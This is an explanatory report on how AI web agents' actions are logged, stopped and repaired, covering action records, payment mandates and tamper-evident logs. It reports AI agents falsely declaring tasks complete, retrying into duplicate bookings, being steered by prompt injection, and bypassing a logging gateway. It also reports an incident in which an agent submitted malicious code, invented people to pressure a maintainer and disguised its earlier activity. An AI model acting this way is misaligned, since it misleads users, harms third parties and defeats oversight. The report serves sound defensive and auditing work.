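# Logging, stopping and recovering AI agents' faulty actions on websites

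## AI agents on websites and how their actions go wrong

An AI agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that carries out a task by taking actions itself. On the web, the tasks are mostly everyday ones, such as filling a shopping cart, booking a table, changing a delivery address or returning a purchase. The agent opens pages, types into forms and presses buttons, much as a person would. Some of those button presses change something outside the agent, for example by placing an order or sending a message. Such a change is an *effect*. Effects make an agent's mistake on a website harder to ignore than a chatbot's wrong answer, which changes nothing until somebody acts on it.

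No developer has managed to prevent these mistakes altogether, so people who build and use agents also need ways to deal with them once they start. They record what the agent did and who permitted it, build controls that stop it partway through a task, and undo or repair what it has already done. None of these is much use alone, because people need the record to repair the damage, and stopping the agent late leaves more to repair.

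### How an agent operates a website

The model in an AI agent only produces text. Software called the *harness* connects it to a browser, tools and accounts, and carries out the actions it proposes. The harness captures the current page and passes it to the model with the user's instruction. The model outputs an action, and the harness executes it and captures the page again. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the harness runs out of time or steps.

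*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for a test bed of seven imitation websites, including a shop, a mail service and a travel booking site. At each step, the text-based agents receive the instruction, the last action, any error message, the page's address and a simplified outline of the page with a short label for every button and field. The model answers with a command such as click('a51'). A second kind of agent receives only a screenshot and answers with coordinates. Neither kind can see the website's database, so an agent has to infer the effect of its action from what the site displays afterwards. The text-based agents also have a limited view of their own past, because their harness replaces the oldest turns with a short summary when the conversation exceeds a fixed budget.

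Most steps in the loop are harmless. An agent can scroll, open a menu, or fill in a form and abandon it without changing the site. The *commit point* is the moment after which the agent's side can no longer undo an effect on its own. For an order, it normally comes when the website's server accepts the submitted form, slightly before the confirmation page appears, and many problems can occur between the two.

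An agent can act on a website by clicking through its pages or by calling a structured tool, a function offered to software with named inputs and a defined reply. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of agents that carry out the same action twice, includes a tool for publishing social media posts. A successful call returns the identifier of the specific post it created, whereas a click returns a new page whose wording the agent must interpret. Tools also have limitations. On one platform in the study, a new post can take up to three minutes to appear in the list an agent would check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. All five browser agents among them worked by clicking, typing and navigating, while 20 of the 30 products supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting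 models to tools.

An agent in the user's own browser usually acts inside the user's logged-in session. After a person signs in, the browser sends a token with every request, and the website treats any request with that token as coming from the account holder. This is convenient when a task involves something behind the login, such as a booking or a saved address. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the help page for a feature that lets the Gemini model operate Chrome, says Gemini can reach the same sites as the user, including those they have signed in to. An agent can instead use a browser on the provider's machines. Google's Gemini Spark agent can do this, but when a site asks for a sign-in there, the task halts until the user takes over.

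An agent working in the user's session can do anything the user can unless the harness restricts it, so an agent that only needs to look up an order can also place one. The website's operator may also not know that an agent is there. Six of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined explicitly presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, attached a cryptographic signature to its requests so that a site could verify where they came from.

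### Who can log, stop or repair

Responsibility for the safeguards falls to several parties, and each sees a different part of what happens.

The user sets the task, can stop it, and can call the company afterwards for help, but may be looking at another tab while the agent works. The agent provider, the company that runs the harness, is best placed to log what the model received and how it responded, and it can end the loop. However, it may have bought the model from another company, and it has no access to a shop's order system. The website holds the authoritative list of orders and bookings and can refuse a request, cancel an order or pay a refund, though it often can't tell which requests came from software.

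Finally, there are the issuers of payment methods and credentials: banks, card companies, and the services that hold passwords or vouch for a sign-in. They can block a charge or withdraw access without the agent's cooperation. For example, Google's Password Manager can sign Gemini in to a site without giving it the password, and the user can remove that permission at any time. However, an issuer knows little about the task, so a bank that sees two identical charges from a hotel cannot tell whether the customer wanted two rooms.

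Staufer and colleagues describe control over agents as fragmented for much the same reason, and note that a website may have no relationship with the developer of the agent using it.

### Abnormal flows and their causes

An *abnormal flow* is a sequence of agent actions that departs from what the user asked for, what was authorised or what the website allows. A sequence can meet one of these standards and fail another, as when a website accepts two bookings for the same night from a user who wanted one. An abnormal flow can occur without an error message, since every click in it may have worked.

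Google warns that Gemini in Chrome might follow instructions incorrectly, click the wrong link or complete a purchase without permission. It might put the wrong quantity in the cart or forget an item. It might also confirm that a task is done when it isn't, or ask the user to take over a step that it could have managed. Google doesn't say how often these errors happen, and experiments are needed to find their causes.

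**Misreading** is the most common cause of failure in the experiments by Yin and colleagues. They ran 519 tasks twice, once on a normal site and once on a site they had altered in a way that a competent user could work around. The strongest agent passed 72% of the tasks on the normal sites and 44.5% on the altered ones. In three quarters of the text-based agents' classified failures on altered sites, the agent declared the run finished although a required change had never happened. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success response and ended the task without checking the order's status. Of the altered runs that these agents declared finished, between 54% and 85% had failed, depending on the model. About a sixth of the altered runs involved a forged success response, so the figures describe how agents perform on faulty websites, and real websites are mostly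 more reliable. None of the models was newer than April 2026. The results are still a good reason not to treat an agent's report that it has finished as evidence that it succeeded.

The agent's own notes are not much more reliable. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed 102 failed runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to find the earliest step or omission in each that materially lowered the chance of success. They found wrong values, half-completed forms and answers given too early. In some failed runs, the agent's running memory recorded high completion even though the agent had missed a click or not saved a form.

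A misreading gets worse when later steps build on it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* retells a user's account of Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands on a computer. Its command to create a folder failed, but it carried on as though the folder existed and destroyed the user's files one by one by "moving" them there. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it could not. The original post has since disappeared, and the case involves no website, but agents on websites can go wrong in the same way.

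**Blind repetition** is a closely related failure. *BrowserForge* (2026) reports that in 29% of runs the agent clicked the same spot four or more times while the page did not change. These clicks mostly waste time because they have no effect, but repeating a click that did have an effect is dangerous. *RetryBench* (2026) explains that an agent cannot easily tell the two situations apart because a request that times out may have failed before it started, may still be running, or may have finished without the agent seeing the result. Trying again completes the task in the first case but risks a duplicate in the other two.

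Common advice to agents does not settle when they should retry an action. *WAREX* (2025), a benchmark that simulates network faults, expects an agent facing a timeout page to refresh and retry as a human would. This is sensible if the page merely failed to load, but risky if the agent was placing an order, because the order may already have gone through. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) instead tells agents never to retry the same action twice and to try a fundamentally different approach. This prevents click loops, but an agent that has placed an order without knowing it will still buy the item twice if it finds another route to the checkout.

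**Hostile page content** works through the same loop. The model receives the page's text together with the user's instruction, so somebody who controls part of the page can plant their own instructions, which may be invisible to a person. This is called *prompt injection*. Google gives the example of a hidden instruction to take private information from the user's email and post it on a public website. Staufer and colleagues found documented vulnerabilities of this kind in two of the five browser agents they covered.

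**Exceeded authority** can occur without an attacker. In 18% of the text-based agents' classified failures in tests by Yin and colleagues, the agent met every requirement of the task but broke a rule about what to leave alone, usually by changing data it should have left unchanged.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, describes a far more serious case in its *Incident Report* of August 2026. AISI ran a cyber security challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 were part of a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, which proposed malicious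 code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

The rate is not a reliable estimate for shopping agents because the conditions were deliberately permissive, nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering, and in several runs a faulty prompt implied that the challenge could not be solved within its scope. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, but then had to work with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had interacted with.

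When **a user changes their mind**, unlike in the other cases, the agent may have done nothing wrong, because its steps were what the user wanted at the time. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this by interrupting agents part-way through a task with a message that added, corrected or withdrew a requirement. After an added requirement, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, reached the new goal within 30 further actions in about 55% of cases, and the others did so in 23% to 44%. It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall the interruption caused, because the underlying tasks are already difficult. GPT-5.5, a later model, completed only 38% of the same set in the best setting that Gan and colleagues audited. The messages also never invalidated work already done, so the experiment does not cover the more awkward case where the user's new wish means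 reversing a finished step.

### An example: moving a hotel stay

Suppose a user has a hotel booking for 200 euros and asks an agent to move the stay to another date. The site has no button for that, so the agent plans to book a new room for 240 euros and then cancel the old booking. It submits the booking form, but the page times out. It submits the form again and receives a confirmation. The site had also accepted the first submission, so there are now two new bookings. The user notices something odd and presses Stop just before the agent cancels the old booking.

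Assume that the stop takes hold at once, that cancelling costs nothing and that every booking counts at its full price. What the user is left with then depends on the timing:

| Moment of the stop | Bookings that exist | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first submission | Old | €200 |
| After the first submission | Old and one new | €440 |
| After the second submission (the example) | Old and two new | €680 |
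| After cancelling the old booking | Two new | €480 |

The user wanted a single new booking at 240 euros, and no row shows that outcome. From the first submission onward, no row shows the user's original situation either. Stopping the agent prevents further effects but doesn't undo earlier ones. Stopping was clearly worthwhile here, since somebody else might have taken the old room after a cancellation, but the user still holds three rooms.

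Getting from three rooms to one requires knowing which bookings exist. The agent saw one timeout and one confirmation, which misleadingly fits a single new booking. If the user now says "forget it, keep my old room", an agent relying on that view will cancel the one new booking it knows about and report that all is well, and the hotel will still expect the guest on the new date. Vanlightly says that the faults that cause an agent's mistake also interfere with its attempt to fix it, and he argues for recovery mechanisms that do not depend on the agent's own picture of events.

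A log kept by the harness would show two submissions, the first without a known result, which is enough to suspect a duplicate. To confirm it, somebody has to match each reservation on the hotel's list to a submission. Choosing which rooms to give up takes more than a log of clicks, because the choice depends on the user's original instruction and anything the user has decided since.

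## What a record of an agent's actions contains

In the hotel example, a log of two submissions was enough to suspect a duplicate booking but not to confirm one. A log's usefulness depends on what the harness records about each action. The harness's entry for an action is called the *action record*. It covers what the agent attempted, the inputs it used, whose authority it acted under and the result. The *authorisation record* is the evidence of who permitted the action, within what limits and until when. It may be stored in a different system, because the party that grants permission often doesn't carry out the action.

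### The fields of an action record

A run identifier groups everything the agent did for one task, and a step identifier picks out a single action. The record should also identify the parent step, which is the step that led to this one. In a short run this is usually the previous step, but the field becomes important when an agent retries something or does several things at once. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that can run independent actions in parallel, so a reader can't tell from the order of its log entries which action led to which. The harness gives every proposed action a fixed identifier, which lets a reader match the permission decision to the execution and the result.

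Each record needs the page or tool that the agent used and the action's start and end times, because the action may have taken effect at any point between them.

The record also needs the *effect-setting arguments*, the inputs that determine what the action will change, such as the recipient of a message, the amount of a payment or the date of a stay. Without them, an entry like "clicked Book now" doesn't show what the agent booked. A structured tool call contains these arguments, but a click such as click('a51') doesn't. The date and price may come from fields the agent filled in several steps earlier, or from defaults it never changed. A harness that works by clicking therefore has to read the form's values when the agent submits it, including any options the website preselected, such as breakfast or a second guest.

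The page state before the action shows what information the agent had, and the page state afterwards shows how the website responded. Neither proves that the action took effect. The forged success responses in the experiments by Yin and colleagues would look convincing in a log. The outcome and the error therefore belong in separate fields, since an error message describes only what the harness detected, which may be very little.

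Finally, the record should identify the versions of the model and the permission policy, since a provider can change either between runs. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adds the versions of the tool definitions and of any *approval gate*, which holds an action until a person accepts or rejects it. The paper discusses how to check companies' claims about their agents, such as a claim that a person approves every external email. Checking such a claim requires knowing which rules were in force at the time.

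For the hotel example, the last three entries might look like this, with invented times and identifiers:

| Field | First submission | Second submission | Cancelling the old booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 7, step 12 | Run 7, step 13 | Run 7, step 14 |
| Parent step | Step 9 (the plan) | Step 12 (a retry) | Step 9 (the plan) |
| Start and end | 10:02:05 to 10:02:35 | 10:02:41 to 10:02:44 | Never started; closed at 10:02:50 |
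| Page | Booking form | Booking form | List of bookings |
| Arguments | 14 May, one room, €240 | 14 May, one room, €240 | Old booking, €200 |
| Page before | Completed form | Completed form | Old booking active |
| Page after | None received | Confirmation of one booking | Unchanged |
| Error | No reply after 30 seconds | None | None |
| Outcome | Unknown | Completed | Cancelled by the user's stop |
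| Model and policy | Model 5.1, policy 3 | Model 5.1, policy 3 | Model 5.1, policy 3 |

"Cancelled" in the last column refers to the agent's action, so the old booking still stands. With these entries, the user can ask the hotel whether, besides the confirmed booking, there is another one for 14 May at €240, made at about 10:02.

### Start events, end events and unknown results

If a harness logs an action only after it has finished, a crash during the action leaves no record of it. Logging each stage as a separate event is safer. In Agentao, every attempted action should produce a permission decision. If the harness goes ahead, it logs a start event and then an end event showing whether the action completed or failed. If the policy denies the action or the user cancels it, the log contains the decision and a cancelled outcome, and the harness must not present the action as an ordinary success.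 Cancelling an action that is already running also produces an end event, so its start event is not left unmatched.

Denied actions are worth logging even though they change nothing, because a series of them may show an agent repeatedly trying to exceed its limits. Agentao also tells the model that the action was denied and instructs it not to attempt the same thing by other means.

For an action that has started and that nobody has cancelled, Jin and colleagues provide only for completion or failure. A timed-out booking doesn't fit this scheme well because the request may have gone through, so logging it as "failed" is a guess. If the harness passes that label back to the model during the run, the model may well submit the form again and make a duplicate booking. A developer who used Agentao for bookings would need to add an "unknown" status.

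One way to do this is to record separately whether the call ended and whether its effect happened. For the first hotel submission, the call ended after 30 seconds and the effect is unknown. If somebody later finds the booking on the hotel's list, they should add an entry that points back to step 12 and leave the original unchanged. Overwriting the original "unknown" would hide why the agent tried again. Agentao's replay log keeps its original entries because the harness can only add events to it.

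A crash of the harness itself is harder to handle because a crashed program cannot write an end event. When the harness restarts, it should look for start events that have no end event and mark their effects as unknown before the agent does anything else. Jin and colleagues describe a design but report no measurements, so it is unknown how reliably the harness keeps starts and ends matched in practice.

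### Text logs, screenshots and recorded reasoning

Text logs are the best source for what the agent attempted. They contain exact values, and a program can search them or compare them with a website's list of orders. But they contain only what a developer decided to include. For example, a log that omits the cancellation terms will not help a user who says the page promised free cancellation.

A screenshot can help in that case, because it captures the price, the small print and the ticked boxes even if nobody decided in advance to record them, and a hotel clerk can easily understand it. But it leaves out anything below the edge of the screen, any hidden text, and the values that the browser actually sent. The model may also never have seen what the screenshot shows, because many agents work from a text outline of the page. A hidden instruction can therefore steer the agent without appearing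 in the screenshot. To find out what the agent was responding to, an investigator needs the exact input that the harness gave the model.

Recorded reasoning is the text that a model produces on the way to an action. It is the only one of these sources that covers why the agent acted. A line such as "the booking failed, so I will submit it again" would explain the duplicate hotel booking. But nothing guarantees that the text reflects what caused the action. It is even weaker evidence of what happened on the website, since Gan and colleagues found overconfident running notes.

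The model's reasoning is therefore best treated as a lead to check. If the harness saved the model's input and version, an investigator can run the same step several times with and without the suspicious sentence on the page to see whether the action changes. This ranking of the sources is based on how each one is produced, not on experiments comparing them.

All of these records can also expose private data. A screenshot of a checkout page may show an address. A log may contain an access token, which lets software into an account, and anyone who can read the log may be able to use that token.

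### Minimum fields in published drafts and conventions

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum set of fields in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, now called AI Identity Management System (AIMS). The July 2026 text, with the short title *AI-Auth* (2026), lists seven items that every audit event must record.

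NHIMG's *What should a minimum audit record include for delegated agent actions?* has a longer list. NHIMG is an advisory group on the identities that software uses to log in to other software.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for tracing requests through software, instead represents a run as a tree of *spans*, one for each operation. Its column in the table describes its special conventions for AI agents as of late 2025, when they were still under development.

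| Field | AIMS minimum | NHIMG list | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person or system it acts for | Yes, if there is one | Yes | Through a general user field |
| Tool or resource | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Action requested | Yes | Declared intent | Type of operation |
| Effect-setting arguments | Not required | Not listed | Optional |
| Permission decision | Yes | Yes | No |
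| Time and linking identifiers | Yes | Yes, including the causing event | Yes, including the parent span |
| Risk assessment | Yes | Trust level | No |
| Withdrawal of access and its cause | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome of the action | Not required | Yes | Status and error type |
| Policy version | Not required | Yes | No |
| Model | Not required | Not listed | Yes |

Zhao criticises the AIMS minimum for requiring logs to record the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, and points out that OWASP, a software security organisation, recommends recording those arguments too. In the hotel example, a log that met only the AIMS minimum could contain two entries for an allowed booking request, with no date, no price and no sign that one of them had timed out.

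The list mainly covers decisions to grant or refuse access. Another part of the IETF draft describes short-lived tokens that can contain the amount of a transaction, and a deployment could log those. But the draft also says operators should be able to reconstruct a whole task, including the resulting actions, and the minimum it sets is not enough for that.

OpenTelemetry can record a tool's arguments and result if a developer switches this on, but it has no standard field for the approval behind a call. The status of a span, its record of one operation, can be "ok", "error" or unset, so a developer would have to add a custom field to show that an action's effect is unknown. The software normally exports a span only after the operation ends, so if the harness crashes during a submission, the trace may lack the action that somebody needs to investigate. A developer could build a good action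 record on top of OpenTelemetry, but would also have to add authorisation fields and an event that is exported when the action starts.

### Who authorised the action

An authorisation record should show who asked, what they allowed, how they approved it and when the permission expires. In the hotel example, it might show that at 10:00 the account holder permitted one new stay at this hotel on 14 May for up to €250, followed by cancellation of the old one, and that this permission expired at 11:00. Each of the two submissions is for the permitted date and within the price limit, so a reader needs to see both, along with the words "one new stay", to tell that the agent exceeded its permission.

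Zhao uses a constructed case to show that it matters who records an approval. A firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve every external email with an attachment before an agent sends it, and the approval must cover the recipient and the attachment. One email met the policy. The agent's log for it refers to a permission, or *grant*. The authorisation server, a separate system that issues grants, recorded the user's approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway delivered the approved attachment to the approved recipient four seconds later.

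For another email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under the user's account, but the authorisation server has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy. For a third email, the agent's entry contains no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable" rather than a violation, because the grant may have existed and its record been lost.

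The chat confirmation is weak evidence because the software under investigation wrote it. The IETF draft says that an agent must not rely on a local confirmation alone. The harness should turn that confirmation into an approval by the authorisation server, for example through a notification on the user's phone. The draft acknowledges that the existing protocol for such notifications is poorly suited to approvals in the middle of a task. Even a proper grant shows only that somebody approved, not that they understood what they were approving.

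Most of this advice applies only where there is an authorisation server. An agent that clicks through a hotel's website in the user's logged-in session has no grant of its own. The only evidence of what the user permitted may be the harness's log, which has the same weakness as the chat confirmation.

When an agent delegates to a second agent, the record should cover the delegation too. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace authority from the user through the operator and the main agent to any sub-agents and finally the tool. In a well-designed system, authority can only narrow along the way. Each handover therefore needs its own entry showing who delegated what to whom, and until when. If the main agent asks a second agent to compare room prices, the second agent should be allowed only to read pages. An attempted booking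 logged under its identifier would then stand out.

Several proposals would make the chain easier to follow:

- The IETF draft builds on OAuth, the standard by which a user can give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. The access token contains one identifier for the agent and another for the user.
- NHIMG's *OAuth on behalf of for AI agents clarifies delegated identity* describes a proposed extension for cases where the app and the agent are different things. The consent screen can name the agent, and the server later checks that the same agent is asking for access.
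- Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, proposes agent identifiers that a platform never reassigns, which would prevent an old log entry from coming to refer to a different agent.
- Agentao records which session started which sub-agent, and whether the sub-agent completed its task, failed or was cancelled.

### What a signed payment mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) turns a user's permission for a purchase into signed data called mandates. The current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy particular items, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them.

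When the user is present, a purchase works roughly as follows:

1. The shop prepares the checkout, with the items and the price, and signs it.
2. The agent prepares both mandates. Each contains a *hash* of the signed checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the checkout changes.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, shows the purchase to the user and obtains a signature.
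4. The credential provider, which holds the user's payment method, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential.
5. The shop checks the checkout mandate against the checkout it signed, and its payment processor takes the money.
6. The shop and the processor each return a receipt that accepts or rejects the mandate and contains that mandate's hash.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* includes sample data for such a purchase. The payment mandate contains a payee called Generic Merchant, an amount of 15000, the currency USD and a transaction identifier. This identifier matches the checkout hash in the accompanying checkout mandate, so nobody can attach the payment to a different basket undetected. The label "mandate.payment.1" identifies the format version, which readers need to interpret the other fields. For example, 15000 could mean dollars or cents.

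If the signatures are valid and the hashes match, the two mandates and their receipts are strong evidence that the shop offered this checkout, that the holder of a trusted key approved it at this price, and that the shop and the processor accepted it. The key may not be the user's, because AP2 also lets a shop or bank trust a list of agent providers in place of the user's own credential. In that case the signature shows that the provider vouched for the user's approval, which is weaker evidence if the dispute is about the provider's agent.

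When the user is absent, the evidence includes *open* mandates, which the user signs to set limits instead of approving a specific purchase. AP2's Payment Mandate can limit the payee, payment method, amount and total budget, and its Checkout Mandate can limit the shops and items. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still leaves time for the task. To make the purchase, the agent signs a *closed* mandate for it. Together, the open and closed mandates prove that the purchase fell within the user's signed limits, but not that the user wanted it. The agent drafts the limits from its own reading of the request, so a misreading can end up in the mandate unless the user notices it on the screen.

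Under AP2, an agent working alone must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection receipt for the previous one. After the hotel's timeout, the agent would have had no receipt, so it would have had to wait. This would have prevented the second booking if the agent followed the rule, but AP2 itself treats the agent as a potential attacker. A related objection, in an individual's draft at the IETF for an audit layer called Cedulon, is that a looping agent can keep spending through a payment system that has already accepted a valid signature.

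Mandates omit other parts of the record, such as whether the goods arrived. According to another IETF draft, on linking AP2 to other systems, the surrounding commerce and payment systems are responsible for refunds and settlement. AP2 does not yet cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, or an automated way to fetch a checkout mandate during a dispute. Cancelling the old hotel booking is not a purchase, so no mandate would cover it, and evidence of the user's permission for that step would have to come from the harness's log.

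## Whether the record is complete and unaltered

In the hotel example, most of the evidence comes from a log that the agent provider's software writes and stores. The provider may have an interest in what the log shows, and even an honest provider can lose entries. Anyone relying on the log needs to know whether anyone has changed an entry, whether anyone has removed one, and whether the harness recorded every action. These questions need different checks, and a log with missing actions can still pass the usual check for tampering.

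### How a hash chain works

A *hash chain* links the entries of a log so that changing one affects all the later ones. For each entry, the logging software computes a hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. For four entries e₁ to e₄ and a hash function H, the stored hashes are:

- h₁ = H(e₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)
- h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)
- h₄ = H(h₃, e₄)

Suppose the hotel log contains the user's permission for one new stay (entry 1), the first submission with an unknown outcome (entry 2), the second submission with its confirmation (entry 3) and the cancellation that the user stopped (entry 4). Somebody changes "unknown" in entry 2 to "failed", which makes the second submission look more reasonable. The edited entry no longer produces h₂. Storing a new h₂ doesn't hide the change, because h₃ depends on the old h₂, and h₄ depends on h₃. Deleting entry 2 breaks the chain in the same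 way.

However, anyone can compute a hash, so a person who can rewrite the whole log can edit entry 2, recompute h₂, h₃ and h₄, and end up with a valid chain. Cutting off the end is even easier, because if entries 3 and 4 are deleted, the remaining two still form a valid chain, with no sign of a second submission. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening the work of AI agents that design genetic sequences, explains that a verifier can detect this only with the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source. A copy of these two values held by another party is called an *external checkpoint*.

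Hashes don't reveal an action that the harness never logged. If the harness doesn't log the second submission, the entry for the cancellation follows the entry for the first submission, and every hash is correct. An external checkpoint would match too, because the log was already incomplete when the other party received it.

| What happens to the log | Hash chain alone | Chain and external checkpoint | Comparison with the hotel's bookings |
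|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits entry 2 but not the hashes | Detects it | Detects it | Shows that the "failed" booking exists |
| Somebody edits entry 2 and recomputes the hashes | Misses it | Detects it | Shows that the "failed" booking exists |
| Somebody cuts off entries 3 and 4 | Misses it | Detects it | Shows one booking too many |
| The harness never logs the second submission | Misses it | Misses it | Shows one booking too many |

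The table assumes that the other party received the checkpoint after the last entry and before any tampering, and that the hotel's own list is correct.

### Signatures and external checkpoints

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed an entry. This protects the log against outsiders, but a harness that holds the key can still sign a false entry. BioFirewall's chain can also use a secret key, which protects against an intruder who can write to the log's storage but doesn't have the key, though not against an administrator who has both the key and access to the storage.

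An external checkpoint makes tampering by the administrator detectable, but only in entries that it already covers. If the provider sends one every hour, somebody can still rewrite up to an hour of entries unnoticed. Who receives the checkpoint also matters. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders must still trust the organisation if it also runs the append-only log. A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of a log and show each to a different auditor. *NovaFabric* (2026) addresses this by having several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it.

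A hash chain can verify even when the record it covers is false or incomplete. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the coding agent aider's own record, then made its harness write false entries. The harness left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

Records can also lose material without tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, so no effects were missing from the logs, but the logs looked complete despite the missing replies.

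### Independent log writers

The obvious remedy is a log written by something the agent cannot control. At a minimum, the agent should not be able to edit the log file. Many current agents protect their files poorly. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four general-purpose agents that run on a user's computer. All four enforced file-access restrictions at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text, so an instruction that got past those restrictions could plausibly reach a log on the same machine.

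*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the log on a separate computer for which the agent has no credentials. A gateway there receives each tool call, decides whether to allow it and adds the decision to a hash chain. But in tests with two agents whose built-in tools remained switched on, the model carried out the sensitive action with those tools and never contacted the gateway. The gateway's log would have been unaltered but would have lacked that action. A developer therefore also has to block any route that bypasses the gateway.

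Numbering the entries helps reveal missing ones on the routes that the independent writer covers. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents involving several agents, places separate recorders at points such as the tool call, and these number the entries on each channel. If entry 43 follows entry 41, an investigator knows that entry 42 is missing. Actions outside those channels receive no number, so numbering can't reveal that they are missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that it guarantees the integrity of the events it records, but not that every event reaches it.

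Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept only an append-only log written by the harness itself, and the other 13 lacked even that. A language model made these judgements from the source code. A model from another company also found no such record, but no person rechecked the results for this particular property.

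### Comparison with a second record

A reviewer can find actions missing from the log by comparing it with a record from another source. The reviewer also has to check for actions that appear only in the log, because these may be invented.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the harness's record was complete and unaltered by keeping a second record outside the harness. It contained every message to and from the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. After fixing the rules for comparing the two records, they altered 66 records from runs with GPT-5.5, each in one place. The comparison caught 64 of the alterations and reported no invented material in 84 unaltered records. On an earlier set, it caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions specified beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless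 cause, and adding exceptions for such cases reduced the false alarms to one.

Careful reading missed more than half of the altered records. Claude Sonnet 5, given one record at a time, flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority among three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

The second record must cover what the agent did as well as what it said. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a passed one before showing the result to the model, so the record of the model's messages also contained the false result. The separate record of finished programs still contained the failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

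All these runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method works on websites. For websites, the second record could come from a network proxy that logs the agent's requests, although the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic to record what the agent submitted. The website's own log or list of bookings could also serve as the second record.

Such a comparison can reveal a discrepancy but not its cause, as Zhao's email example also shows. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three external emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its harness didn't log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. An extra hotel booking made in the user's logged-in session would raise the same three possibilities.

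Zhao also sets out what it takes to support two common claims:

- **"Our logs are complete and tamper-proof."** An auditor needs to check the signatures and the chain against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, and test completeness against a record that the agent doesn't write. Even then, the auditor can't show that nobody could tamper with the log.
- **"Every external action is logged."** An auditor needs to match the log in both directions with an independent record that every relevant action must pass through. The match can't rule out an action that bypassed every recorded route.

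A claim that the log is complete is much easier to disprove than to support, because a single confirmed action missing from the log disproves it.

### Entries lost under load

Logs also lose entries for more ordinary reasons, such as several processes writing to the same file at once. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured this in a system where a planner drafts each action, a gate decides on it, an executor runs it and an auditor reviews the log. When actions ran one after another, the log contained every required stage. With concurrent writers, it silently lost records:

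| Processes writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The test also left 12 torn lines. Jing then let only one process write at a time and forced each entry onto the disk before continuing. No records went missing in five runs each with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. That delay is probably acceptable for an agent that already waits seconds for a web page. The program that read the log skipped malformed lines without warning, so an auditor could have reviewed a damaged log without knowing it. A separate check has to count the malformed lines.

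A growing log can also slow the agent down, because the gate and the executor look up earlier entries before an action runs. At 50,000 lines, finding a recent entry took about 164 milliseconds, and finding the oldest took 676. Reading the file backwards reduced these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would fill 50,000 lines within a month or two. These figures come from one implementation on one Windows computer, so they won't carry over to other systems, but any system is worth testing with concurrent writers.

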